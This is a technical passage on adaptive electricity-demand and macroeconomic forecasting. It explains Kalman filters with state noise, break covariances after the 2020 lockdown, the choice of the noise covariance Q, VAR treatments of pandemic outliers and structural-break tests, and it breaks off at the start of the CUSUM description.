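A forgetting factor discounts old data at the same rate for every coefficient. A break term can apply to selected coefficients, but the forecaster has to specify the date of the break. Dynamic coefficients can adapt at different rates without a break date. The forecaster assumes that each coefficient changes a little every day, some faster than others, and updates all of them after every observation.

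The usual formulation is a state-space model, in which hidden coefficients change over time and the forecaster sees them only through noisy observations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t&=x_t^\top\theta_t+\varepsilon_t, &\varepsilon_t&\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\\
\theta_{t+1}&=\theta_t+\eta_t, &\eta_t&\sim\mathcal N(0,Q).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the earlier regression, except that $\theta$ can now change from day to day. In the second, the coefficients follow a random walk, so each day's values are the previous day's plus a random step with mean zero. The observation noise variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much demand scatters around its expected value, and the state noise covariance $Q$ sets the size of the steps. An entry of 0.01 on the diagonal of $Q$ means that the corresponding coefficient typically moves by about 0.1 a day, and an entry of 0 holds it fixed.

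A random walk has no preferred direction, so the best guess for tomorrow's coefficients is the current estimate. The model can therefore adjust to a recovery from lockdown only after it appears in the data.

### One step of the recursion

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the hidden coefficients one observation at a time. At the start of day $t$, it has an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ and a covariance matrix $P_t$ that measures the estimate's uncertainty. It then carries out the following steps that day.

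1. Forecast demand as $\hat y_t=x_t^\top\hat\theta_t$. The variance of this forecast is $v_t=x_t^\top P_tx_t+\sigma^2$, which is the uncertainty about the coefficients plus the noise.
2. Observe demand and compute the error $e_t=y_t-\hat y_t$.
3. Compute the gain $K_t=P_tx_t/v_t$, which has one entry for each coefficient.
4. Correct the coefficients: $\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+K_te_t$.
5. Compute the new uncertainty: $P_{t+1}=P_t-K_tx_t^\top P_t+Q$. The observation reduces it, and the next random step adds $Q$.

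If the model is right and the variances are known, this gives the exact mean and covariance of the coefficients given all past data.

The gain determines how much each coefficient changes in response to a forecast error. A coefficient changes more if it is more uncertain and if its input is larger that day. Suppose a model has only a level, with variance 0.1, and a multiplier on the heating effect, with variance 0.02, and that $\sigma^2=1$. On a cold day the heating input is 1.5. The forecast variance is $0.1+0.02\times1.5^2+1=1.145$, so the gain is 0.087 for the level and 0.026 for the multiplier. If demand is 2 units below the forecast, the level falls by 0.17 and the multiplier by 0.05. If the true cause was a lockdown, the change to the multiplier is a mistake, and the filter needs days with other temperatures to undo it.

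The gain depends only on the inputs, the starting uncertainty, $\sigma^2$ and $Q$, not on the forecast errors. An error ten times the usual size therefore produces a correction ten times the usual size. Such an error is nearly impossible under the model, given the forecast variance, but the recursion does not use this information.

### Static coefficients

With $Q=0$ the coefficients never move, and new data only refine the estimate. The uncertainty then follows a simple rule:

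$$P_{t+1}^{-1}=P_t^{-1}+\frac{x_tx_t^\top}{\sigma^2}.$$

Every observation adds information and nothing takes any away. If the filter starts from $\hat\theta_1=0$ and $P_1=\sigma^2I$, its estimate on day $t$ is, as Obst and colleagues point out,

$$\hat\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\left(\sum_{s<t}(y_s-x_s^\top\theta)^2+\|\theta\|^2\right).$$

The static filter is a ridge regression on all past data, least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A day from eight years ago counts as much as yesterday. The gain therefore shrinks roughly like $1/t$, and after a break the filter adapts slowly, like a model refitted to all the data.

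*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) describes the correction in step 4 as a gradient step, a small move of the coefficients in the direction that reduces the latest squared error. The step size goes to zero when $Q=0$ but not when $Q$ is positive. The paper also reports tests of both versions on forecasts of net load (consumption minus local wind and solar output) in 14 regions of Great Britain. A score of 1 in the table means an error as large as that of always forecasting the region's average.

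| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model fitted to data up to 2018 | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 |
| The same model refitted every day | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 |
| Static Kalman filter | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 |

The static filter does almost exactly as well as daily refitting, as the ridge formula suggests, and takes much less computation. Running it over the whole data set takes less than fitting the additive model once. Only the dynamic filter kept its error nearly constant through the pandemic. In seven US cities, its advantage over the static filter was smaller, with an error of 0.194 against 0.206 in 2020.

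### A positive Q in an example with one coefficient

In a model with a single coefficient whose input is always 1, the coefficient is the level of demand. If the observation noise variance and the prior variance are both 1, the static filter has $P=1/501$ and a gain of about 0.002 after 500 normal days. If the level then drops suddenly, the filter closes a share $k/(501+k)$ of the gap between its estimate and the new level in the next $k$ days, or about 6% in 30 days.

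With a positive $Q$, each observation removes $P^2/(P+1)$ from the uncertainty and each random step adds $Q$. The uncertainty settles where the two are equal:

$$P=\frac{Q+\sqrt{Q^2+4Q}}{2},\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+1}.$$

For $Q=0.01$ this gives $P\approx0.105$ and a gain of about 0.095. Each day the filter closes 9.5% of the gap that remains.

| $Q$ | Gain before the drop | Forecast variance in quiet times | Gap closed in 3 days | in 7 days | in 30 days |
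|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.6% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 1.032 | 9% | 20% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.105 | 26% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 1.370 | 61% | 89% | nearly 100% |

Reacting faster increases the forecast variance. The filter calculates a variance of 1.105 for its forecasts, and about half of the excess over the noise variance of 1 comes from random steps in the level that the model allows for. If the level stays constant, the actual mean squared error with $Q=0.01$ is only about 1.05. After a drop of twice the noise's standard deviation, the dynamic filter reduces the total squared error in the first 30 days by about as much as it adds over 1,900 quiet days, so one such break every five years would justify using it.

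A positive $Q$ may cause no loss of accuracy even when there is no sudden break, because real demand drifts. The table gives the RMSE in megawatts that Obst and colleagues found for French demand.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Static filter | 1,077 | 2,923 | 1,588 |
| Exponential forgetting | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
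| Dynamic filter | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |

The dynamic filter had a 10% lower RMSE than the unadapted model before the lockdown. During the first month of lockdown, the static filter was only 1% better than no adaptation.

### State noise and forgetting

Exponential forgetting uses the same update as the Kalman filter, except that step 5 divides the uncertainty left after the observation by $\lambda$ instead of adding $Q$. With a single coefficient, the two are equivalent in the long run. The gain under forgetting settles at $1-\lambda$, so $Q=0.01$ corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.905$, a memory of about ten days.

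When there are several coefficients, forgetting inflates all the uncertainty by the same percentage, while $Q$ adds a separate amount for each coefficient. With $Q$, a forecaster can let the level change quickly and keep the time-of-year effect nearly constant.

The difference is largest for inputs that are usually zero. With $\lambda=0.95$, the variance of a bank holiday coefficient grows by a factor of $1/0.95^{100}$, or about 170, in the 100 days after a holiday, so a single noisy holiday can overwrite almost everything the model had learned about holidays. With $Q=0.0001$ for this coefficient, a variance of 0.01 grows to 0.02 over the same period. However, forgetting requires choosing only one number, and Obst and colleagues found it nearly as accurate as the dynamic filter outside the first month of lockdown. More recently, *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) uses a filter that combines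 both methods, dividing the old uncertainty by a forgetting factor and then adding $Q$.

### Adapting a large model with frozen curves

The French additive model has too many spline weights for a filter to follow a break with one observation a day. Obst and colleagues therefore freeze the fitted curves and adapt one multiplier for each:

$$y_t=\theta_{0,t}+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_{j,t}\,\bar f_j(x_t)+\varepsilon_t .$$

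Here $\bar f_j$ is the fitted effect $j$ minus its average over the training data, divided by its standard deviation. This scaling gives a step of a given size a comparable influence on the forecast for every effect. The day-type levels count as one effect, as do the seven coefficients on the previous day's load. With the weekly lag and the six curves, there are nine multipliers, plus the intercept $\theta_{0,t}$.

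The ten coefficients can react quickly, and the model keeps what it learned about cold spells and August holidays over eight years. The multipliers can also compensate for missing inputs. In the British study, de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues removed the installed solar and wind capacity from the model, which had used it to scale the effects of sunshine and wind. The unadapted model's error in 2019 rose by more than 10%, while the adapted model's fell by 0.4%. The filter could raise the multiplier on sunshine as people installed more panels.

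The filter can't learn new shapes. A multiplier can stretch or flatten a temperature curve but can't move the temperature at which people start heating. The multiplier also can't adjust days of the week separately. The lockdown lowered the coefficient on the previous day's load for Monday and raised it for Saturday, but a shared multiplier can only scale both up or both down. The profile of demand over the day can still take any shape, because each of the 48 half-hours has its own model and filter. However, this means the 8 a.m. filter can't use that morning's error at 7:30.

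Freezing also works for models that are not sums of curves. The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear regression on the outputs of the layer before it, and its coefficients can be adapted in place of the multipliers. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) forecast a city-sized load after the pandemic began. They froze all but the last layer of a small network and ran the filter on the ten values that feed into that layer. The filter in *The Premise Is the Problem* keeps the whole network frozen and adapts only a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 forecast steps.

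Keisler and Brégère (2024), in *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting*, compared an additive model and a neural network on French demand from January 2023 to May 2024, after households and firms had started to save energy. Without adaptation, the additive model had a MAPE of 7.43% and the neural network 2.99%. With a Kalman filter updated daily, they reached 2.02% and 1.95%. Adaptation removed nearly all of the gap between the two models, at least in a period when the main problem was an outdated demand level.

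The frozen-effects filter is still in use. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026), two of whose authors work for French grid operators, applies it to national demand with real weather forecasts. With Météo-France's forecasts, the filter's day-ahead RMSE was 1,117 MW in 2023 and 1,004 MW in 2024.

### How forecasters choose Q

For point forecasts, only the ratios $Q/\sigma^2$ and $P_1/\sigma^2$ matter, since multiplying all the variances by the same number leaves the gain unchanged. Obst and colleagues set $P_1/\sigma^2$ to the identity matrix and choose $Q/\sigma^2$ by maximum likelihood on the training data. The filter gives a forecast $\hat y_t$ and a variance $v_t$ for each past day, and the best $Q$ is the one under which the demand that followed was most probable. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

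$$-\frac12\sum_t\left(\log v_t+\frac{e_t^2}{v_t}\right).$$

If $Q$ is too small, the estimate lags behind the true coefficients and the errors are larger than the variance implies. If $Q$ is too large, the estimate responds too strongly to noise and the variance is larger than necessary.

The standard tool for this problem is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the path of the hidden coefficients for given variances and re-estimating the variances from that path. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure stops at whichever local peak it reaches. Obst and colleagues rejected EM because nothing guarantees that this peak is the highest, and de Vilmarest and Goude report that it performed poorly on the competition data. In *Modèles espace-état pour la prévision de séries temporelles*, de Vilmarest (2022) replaces EM with a grid search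 because maximizing the likelihood is not a convex problem.

The search covers diagonal matrices whose entries are powers of two from $2^{-30}$ to 1. With ten coefficients, there are about $8\cdot10^{14}$ of these, so it proceeds greedily:

1. Start from $Q=0$.
2. Compute the likelihood of every matrix that differs from the current one in a single entry. This takes about 300 runs of the filter.
3. Keep the best of these and go back to step 2, as long as the likelihood improves.

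Obst and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 runs. The greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best matrix either. Its advantage is probably that an entry can jump from zero to any value on the grid in one step, whereas EM increases the likelihood in small steps.

A diagonal $Q$ also assumes that the coefficients move independently. In a lockdown, they move together.

The computation needed for the search grows with the square of the number of coefficients. Keisler and Brégère found the search unusable for the last layer of their networks, so they tuned $Q$ along with the architecture by training many candidate networks and keeping those with the lowest error on 2021 and 2022 after adaptation.

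### A Q from calm years

Choosing $Q$ by its likelihood on normal years favours values that suit those years. For the additive model in the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude fitted $Q/\sigma^2$ to data up to 1 January 2020. Three of the seven diagonal entries were zero, and the largest, for the smoothed temperature, was $2^{-8}$. The other three lay between $2^{-17}$ and $2^{-14}$. By the formula from the one-coefficient example, a coefficient closes half of a gap in about 11 days if its entry is $2^{-8}$, about three months if it is $2^{-14}$, and more than eight months if it is $2^{-17}$.

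Including a lockdown in the training data would help only modestly, because a constant $Q$ describes an average rate of movement. One jump of two standard deviations in 2,800 days averages out to a variance of 0.0014 per day. A filter with that $Q$ has a gain of 0.037, so five days after the next jump it has closed only about 17% of the gap.

In the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude also tried a larger $Q$, the same for all coefficients, which they set using data from 2020. The table shows the MAE in megawatts from 18 January to 16 February 2021, for a load that averages 1,100 MW.

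| Model | Q fitted to data before 2020 | Larger Q from 2020 data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (past loads only) | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| Additive model | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 13.0 | 12.4 |

The larger $Q$ was better for all four models, though only slightly for the autoregression, which already relies on recent loads. The paper also reports that a uniform $Q$ of this kind did not give the best results on earlier data. A value that suits one regime can be too large or too small for another.

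Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, show how much the choice of $Q$ can matter. They fitted additive models to French data from 2017 to 2020, excluding the lockdowns, and tested them on 2023 and 2024. A handcrafted model had a MAPE of 7.95% without adaptation, which fell only to 5.07% with a $Q$ chosen by greedy search on the same lockdown-free data. For a model whose formula came from an automated search, adaptation with a $Q$ chosen in this way made no real difference (8.10% against 8.03%). When the automated search chose the formula and $Q$ together, to minimise the error of the adapted forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the MAPE was 2.20%.

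The models in this comparison differ in search method, formula and the data used to choose $Q$. The results of Keisler and Brégère suggest that the data matter most. Their additive model also got its $Q$ from a greedy search, but on data from 2020 to 2022, and it reached 2.02% on nearly the same test period. The two studies are not quite comparable, since Das and colleagues updated their models only once a week.

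In the first month of the French lockdown, the dynamic filter's RMSE was 2,351 MW, 21% lower than without adaptation but still 2.4 times its level before the break. The filter would have reacted faster with a larger constant $Q$. In the one-coefficient example, closing 90% of a gap in five days takes a gain of 0.37 and a $Q$ of about 0.22. On days when the coefficient doesn't change, that filter's mean squared error would be 23% above the noise variance, compared with 5% for $Q=0.01$. To avoid this extra error in stable periods, a forecaster can raise $Q$ only at the break date, or use a filter that estimates $Q$ as it runs, like the one de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2021) propose in *Viking*.

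## Break covariances and the choice between a break and noise

A break covariance is a large value of $Q$ that the filter uses once, at the break date $T$. On all other days $Q$ keeps its usual value, so the filter stays steady in normal times but can still adapt within days to a break that the forecaster knows about. Obst and colleagues used

$$
\frac{Q_t}{\sigma^2}=\begin{cases} I & t=T,\\ \text{the usual value (0 in the static filter)} & t\neq T.\end{cases}
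$$

In step 5 of the recursion, the identity matrix $I$ adds 1 to the variance of every coefficient, in units of the observation noise variance. The estimates do not change, because $Q$ plays no part in step 4. Obst and colleagues wanted to avoid any assumption about the lockdown, so they reused the matrix that initialized the filter in 2012. Just after the break date, the coefficient variances are about as large as they were on the filter's first day, but the filter keeps the estimate learned from eight years of data. The next few observations then determine the new coefficients.

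### The effect in the example with one coefficient

The static filter in the earlier example had a gain of 0.002 after 500 normal days. Suppose the forecaster adds a break covariance of 1 on the evening before the level drops. The gain on the first day after the drop is then about 1/2, on the second day 1/3 and on the third 1/4. The share of the gap that remains is 1/2 after one day, $1/2\times2/3=1/3$ after two and 1/4 after three. In general, a break covariance of $q$ (in units of $\sigma^2$) closes a share

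$$\frac{kq}{1+kq}$$

of the gap in $k$ days. With $q=1$ this is 50% after one day, 75% after three and 90% after nine.

The last two columns of the table give the squared error that the filter adds to the noise over the first 30 forecasts, in units of $\sigma^2$.

| Break covariance | Gap closed in 1 day | in 3 days | in 9 days | Added error, drop of $2\sigma$ | Added error, no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
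| None | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% | 113 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 23% | 47% | 33 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 91% | 97% | 99% | 8 | 3.7 |

A false alarm with $q=1$ adds 2.4 to the error, while a break covariance at the right moment reduces it by more than 100. A forecaster who can date a large break therefore risks little by adding one. For a drop of $0.3\sigma$, the filter with $q=1$ does no better than the filter without a break covariance. No value of $q$ improves the forecast for the first day of the new regime, which accounts for 4 of the 9 units of error in the third row.

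The static filter's gain continues to fall after the break. By the end of the first French lockdown, eight weeks later, it would be below 0.02 again, and the filter would need a second break covariance to follow the reopening. With the usual $Q$ of 0.01, the dynamic filter closes 92% of the gap in the first nine days, slightly more than the static filter. Its gain then settles at its usual level, so it can follow a gradual recovery.

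### The size and shape of the matrix

The share $kq/(1+kq)$ is the same as for the penalised break term with $\kappa=1/q$. A break covariance on the intercept alone is therefore equivalent to a penalised level shift, and the identity matrix is equivalent to giving every coefficient a new value with a penalty on how far it moves. The best penalty was $\sigma^2/\delta^2$, so the best $q$ is $\delta^2/\sigma^2$, the square of the expected jump measured in noise standard deviations.

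The French identity matrix allows for a larger jump than the one-coefficient example suggests. Each of the nine standardised effects has a mean square of 1 over the training data, and the intercept adds another 1. On an average day, the matrix therefore adds about $10\sigma^2$ to the forecast variance, which implies a typical shift in demand of $3.2\sigma$. This is close to the rough estimate of $2.5\sigma$ for the lockdown. If the next day had the same inputs, its forecast would be corrected by 10/11 of the first day's error.

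With a single coefficient, too large a $q$ does little harm. With ten, many combinations of coefficient changes can explain one error, and the filter divides the correction among the coefficients according to that day's inputs. Suppose a model has a level and a heating multiplier, with a break covariance of 1 for both and almost no uncertainty before the break. Demand then falls by $2\sigma$ every day, regardless of the weather. The first day is cold, with a heating input of 1.5. The filter lowers the level by 0.47 and the multiplier by 0.71, which corrects about three quarters of the forecast error for an equally cold day. But for a mild day with a heating input of −1, the forecast rises by 0.24, although demand has fallen by 2. Once the filter has also observed that mild day, the level is 1.32 lower than before the break and the multiplier only 0.08 lower.

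If the forecaster puts the whole break covariance on the level, the first correction lowers the level by 1.0 for every day. This works better than the identity matrix if only the level changed. If the heating effect changed as well, the static filter will take hundreds of days to adjust to it. With the identity matrix, the filter can adjust the heating effect sooner, but the early forecasts are erratic, especially if the new days don't resemble each other. A very large matrix makes the forecasts more erratic. With 100 on the diagonal instead of 1, ten coefficients can fit the first ten observations almost exactly, including their noise.

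A forecaster who expects the coefficients to change in a particular pattern can use a non-diagonal covariance matrix, whose off-diagonal entries allow coefficients to jump together. In the extreme case $Q_T=q\,dd^\top$, the vector $d$ fixes the proportions in which the coefficients change, and the filter estimates only how far they move along $d$.

Adding the break covariance on the wrong date increases the error more than giving it the wrong size. In the one-coefficient example with a drop of $2\sigma$, the error added over 30 days is 9 when the date is right, 18 when the break covariance comes three days early and 21 when it comes three days late. When it comes late, the filter barely adjusts for three days. When it comes early, observations from the old regime remove part of the added variance before the break happens, so the filter adjusts more slowly afterwards. With a break covariance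 30 days early, the filter closes only 22% of the gap in the first nine days of the new regime.

### Intervention in Bayesian forecasting

Forecasters used the idea long before 2020. In a 1976 article on Bayesian forecasting, Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens described sales and similar series with state-space models built from components such as a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. Mike West and Harrison later developed the practice of intervention in their textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*. A forecaster who hears that a competitor is about to withdraw a product raises the uncertainty of the level for the month of the withdrawal and leaves that of the seasonal pattern unchanged. The estimated level then adjusts quickly to the next sales figures, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess the size of the change.

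Intervention can also shift the estimate itself. Under the French break covariance, a rise and a fall in demand are equally likely, although nobody expected a lockdown to raise demand. A forecaster could have lowered the intercept by a rough guess of the drop and added a variance for the error in that guess. This would have improved the forecast for the first day, which a break covariance alone cannot do.

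Harrison and Stevens also proposed modelling several explanations of the same series side by side. Each new observation could follow from no change, a step in the level, a change in the slope or a passing disturbance. The first three differ in the state noise. The fourth has a large observation noise variance, so the forecast should mostly ignore a surprise instead of adapting to it.

### State noise against observation noise

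With one coefficient, the gain is $P/(P+\sigma^2)$. A break covariance raises $P$ and moves the gain towards 1, so the filter gives new data more weight, whereas a large $\sigma^2$ moves the gain towards 0. In the dynamic filter with a usual gain of 0.095, adding 100 to $P$ raises the gain to 0.99, while adding 100 to $\sigma^2$ lowers it to 0.001. Both changes give the same forecast variance, $P+\sigma^2$, so a large error is equally likely under either.

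*Detection of Structural Distortions in Functional Time Series* (2026) makes the same distinction between outliers from the observation process and those from the state equation. It uses a robust Kalman filter, which limits the influence of extreme errors. This protects the coefficients from a faulty meter or a strike, but after a real break it would slow adaptation when the errors are largest.

The estimates of the two variances also affect each other. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) reports that if the training data contain outliers, the usual methods often overestimate the observation noise and underestimate the state noise. The filter then reacts too slowly to later changes. For live forecasting, the paper proposes a filter that flags an extreme observation as an outlier but also lets the uncertainty about the state grow faster afterwards,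 so it recovers sooner if the flag was wrong. In tests on data without outliers, however, this filter had larger errors than an ordinary Kalman filter with the same parameters.

### Macroeconomic models after March 2020

Macroeconomists had to choose between these responses in the spring of 2020. Their standard tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several economic series from the past values of all of them. US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its usual monthly change. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, added a scale factor $s_t$ to the usual model:

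$$y_t=C+B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+s_t\varepsilon_t .$$

The factor $s_t$ is 1 before March 2020, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then decays towards 1. Dividing the equation by $s_t$ gives an ordinary regression in which each month has the weight $1/s_t^2$. The estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April 2020 had about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month. Leaving a month untreated is equivalent to setting $s_t=1$, and dropping it is equivalent to making $s_t$ infinite.

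Lenza and Primiceri estimated the model on US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. When they left the three months untreated, the estimated responses to a rise in unemployment became explosive. With the scale factors, the responses were very similar to those of a model that excluded the three months. Dropping the data was therefore acceptable for estimating coefficients, but in their view not for forecasting, because a model estimated without the pandemic data produces ranges that are far too narrow. Since the data ended in May, their own ranges depended on a prior centred on a 20% monthly decline in the extra volatility. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says more cautiously that dropping the data may underestimate uncertainty.

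Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler treatment in real time. They ended the estimation sample in January 2020 and published forecasts of eleven US series every month from April 2020 to August 2021. At the end of April, the model forecast a 2.8% fall in GDP for the second quarter, but the actual fall was 9.4%. A month later its forecast was too pessimistic, with GDP 15 to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021. GDP returned to that level before the end of 2021.

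The second failure shows a limit of discounting. A month dropped from the estimation still affects the starting point of the forecast. The coefficients came from normal times, when shocks to the economy last, and the model applied that persistence to the April collapse. Including the spring data in the estimation made the forecast worse, and its median fell to more than 40% below the December level.

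From July 2020 on, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping the later data. When they applied the scale factors of Lenza and Primiceri to the same model in 2021, the central forecasts were similar but the ranges were unreasonably wide, because the estimated extra volatility declined too slowly. The evidence on the ranges is only suggestive, because it covers seventeen forecast dates and Schorfheide and Song compare plots instead of average errors.

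Both treatments need a person to say which months were abnormal. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) estimates them from the data instead. Many VARs already allow the variance of the shocks to drift, but these changes are persistent, so one extreme month leads to forecasts of high volatility for years. The paper adds a second volatility factor for each series, which equals 1 in most months and occasionally jumps to between 2 and 20 for a single month. Its preferred version also has fat-tailed errors, which make moderate outliers more common.

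In a model of 16 monthly US series, the estimated volatility of payroll growth was below 10 before the pandemic. With drifting volatility alone, the estimate rose to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in September. With an outlier component added, it peaked at about 90, but the lasting part of the volatility never exceeded about 12. Forecasts of annualised payroll growth in May were −136% from a VAR with constant variance, −17.8% with drifting volatility and −20.1% with drifting volatility and the outlier component. Payrolls rose in May, so all three forecasts had the wrong sign.

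The outlier model without fat tails fitted the data from March 2020 to February 2021 best. A version that treated extreme observations as missing scored about 950 log points below the model with drifting volatility alone, because it assigned almost no probability to the next extreme month. Most of the gain from the outlier component came from the first four months of the pandemic, and without them it fitted about as well as plain drifting volatility. The main reason to include an outlier component is therefore to improve forecast ranges in a crisis. In the calmer period from 1975 to 2017, the preferred version still forecast slightly better than drifting volatility alone.

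### COVID as a separate cause

Ng treats COVID as a new shock, a health event that moved the data alongside the usual economic shocks, rather than as a set of outliers or a change in the economy. She removes its effect with her COVID indicators. Without any adjustment, the main factor behind US real activity was 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 crisis. The usual outlier adjustment still left it 13 standard deviations below the mean. Once the COVID variation was removed, the responses to economic shocks resembled those from before 2020. The responses to the COVID shock were much larger but shorter-lived, which is consistent with the May forecast from Schorfheide and Song's model overstating the length of the slump.

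There is also an argument for giving extreme months more weight. A regression slope is estimated more precisely when its input varies more, and the data varied far more in spring 2020 than in the previous decades. Davis and Ng (2022), in *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shocks*, study VARs in which the shock to one variable has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. They prove that the least squares estimates of that variable's effects then converge faster than in the standard case as data accumulate. This holds only if the coefficients are the same before, during and after the disaster, which is in doubt when a break may have occurred.

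As a compromise between dropping the pandemic data and keeping them, *Pandemic Priors* gives each pandemic month its own dummy, with a prior on the size of the dummy's effect. If the prior is loose, the months drop out of the estimation. The prior it found best discounts most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

### What forecasters do now

Recent models tend to combine the treatments. Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, fit a model of 118 euro area series to pre-COVID data, estimate the COVID effects, and fit the model again after removing them. The COVID effects consist of a factor that shifts the levels of the series in 2020 and 2021 only, and a scale factor for the shock variance that can stay above 1 for longer. The model therefore includes both a temporary level shift and a period of high noise. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale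 Bayesian VARs* (2025) lets the coefficients follow random walks, as in the Kalman filter, and adds fat-tailed errors because moving coefficients alone may not handle the COVID outliers.

*Shock covariates and continuous memory* (2026) still uses indicators, adding a COVID index and the oil price to a standard time-series model of Ecuador's GDP. The rise in the index in the second quarter of 2020 corresponds to about 16.6 percentage points of lost growth. Simple rules for discarding outliers do not settle whether to treat a shock as a break or as noise. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), one such rule removes 40 observations from the 2020 data, but the main common factor still shows an enormous fall.

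Later data mostly support the view that the relations between US macroeconomic series did not change permanently. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, model 151 series with the usual common factors and an additional COVID factor. The COVID shock closely followed COVID deaths, and the unusual dynamics had largely disappeared by late 2022. Reichlin (2025), in *Recovering from Covid by Stock and Watson*, dates the end of the exceptional period to late 2021 and considers the result consistent with the approach of Lenza and Primiceri.

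The French break covariance still makes sense, because the lockdown gave a daily model many more observations than a monthly one. A monthly VAR gets two or three unusual observations before the recovery, so learning the lockdown relation would improve almost none of its forecasts and would make the later ones worse. A daily electricity model has to forecast 56 days under that relation and can learn most of it in the first ten.

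### The second day of a shock

The forecast error on the first bad day was $-2.8\sigma$, about 3,000 MW in the French case. It could have come from a break with a variance of $6\sigma^2$, roughly the lockdown's size, or from a burst of observation noise with the same extra variance. The first error has a mean of zero and a variance of $7\sigma^2$ under either explanation, so it is equally probable under both and can't change the odds, however large it is. The 48 half-hourly errors of that day add little information, since a one-day strike would also lower demand for most of the day.

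The forecasts for the second day still differ widely, because the filter corrects by 6/7 of the error, or $2.4\sigma$, if the error is modelled as a break, and by almost nothing if it is modelled as noise. If the forecaster considers both equally likely, a correction of $1.2\sigma$ minimises the expected squared error. As with the dummy and the level shift, only outside information can justify a correction closer to either extreme.

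If the second error, measured against the old forecast, is again $-2.8\sigma$, that error is about 35 times as probable under the break as under a one-day disturbance, leaving lagged loads aside. If the second error is zero, the one-day disturbance is about six times as probable as the break. It is harder to distinguish a break from a period of high noise that lasts for weeks, as in the model of Lenza and Primiceri, because the errors in such a period are as large as those after a break, although their signs vary. A second error of $-2.8\sigma$ then favours the break by only 3 to 1. If the same error recurs on the third and fourth days, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and then to almost 50 to 1. A forecaster with daily data can therefore tell the two apart within a week, while one with monthly data has to wait until the summer for the same four observations.

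## Breaks whose date is not known

A break covariance requires the date of the break. In March 2020 that date came from the government, but the energy savings of autumn 2022 built up over five weeks, and forecasters had to find the shift in the data. Statisticians have long had tests for this, though most were designed to date past breaks.

### Tests for breaks

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 applies when the candidate date is given. It compares one regression on all $n$ observations with two separate regressions, one before the date and one after it. Let $S_{\text{all}}$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their sums of squared errors and $p$ the number of coefficients. The test statistic is

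$$F=\frac{(S_{\text{all}}-S_1-S_2)/p}{(S_1+S_2)/(n-2p)} .$$

Two regressions always fit the data at least as well as one. If there is no break, the improvement per extra coefficient is about the size of the noise variance, so $F$ is close to 1. A much larger $F$ is evidence of a break. If there are fewer new observations than coefficients, the second regression has no unique solution. For this case, Chow proposed another version of the test, which checks whether the old model's errors on the new data are unusually large.

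The test detects large breaks sooner than small ones. For a single level with plentiful old data, a test at 5% significance has a 52% chance of detecting a drop of $2\sigma$ after one day, 81% after two and 99% after five. For a drop of $0.3\sigma$, the chance is 10% after five days and reaches 80% after 87 days.

These figures hold only if the date is chosen without using the data. If the forecaster tests every date and reports the one with the largest $F$, that $F$ will often be high by chance. For one coefficient, the 5% threshold therefore rises from 3.84 to about 8.7.

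Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several unknown dates. Their method chooses the dates that minimise the total squared error of the separate regressions. Trying every combination of dates would be hopeless, but the best split of the first $k$ observations with $m$ breaks can be built from the best splits with $m-1$:

$$V_m(k)=\min_{j<k}\big[V_{m-1}(j)+S(j+1,k)\big],$$

where $S(j+1,k)$ is the squared error of one regression on observations $j+1$ to $k$. For 3,000 days there are about 4.5 million such segments, whatever the number of breaks, and each needs only a cheap update of the previous one. Further tests then decide how many breaks to keep.

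CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed for industrial quality control in 1954, monitors data as they arrive. To detect a fall in demand, the forecaster updates a running sum every day,

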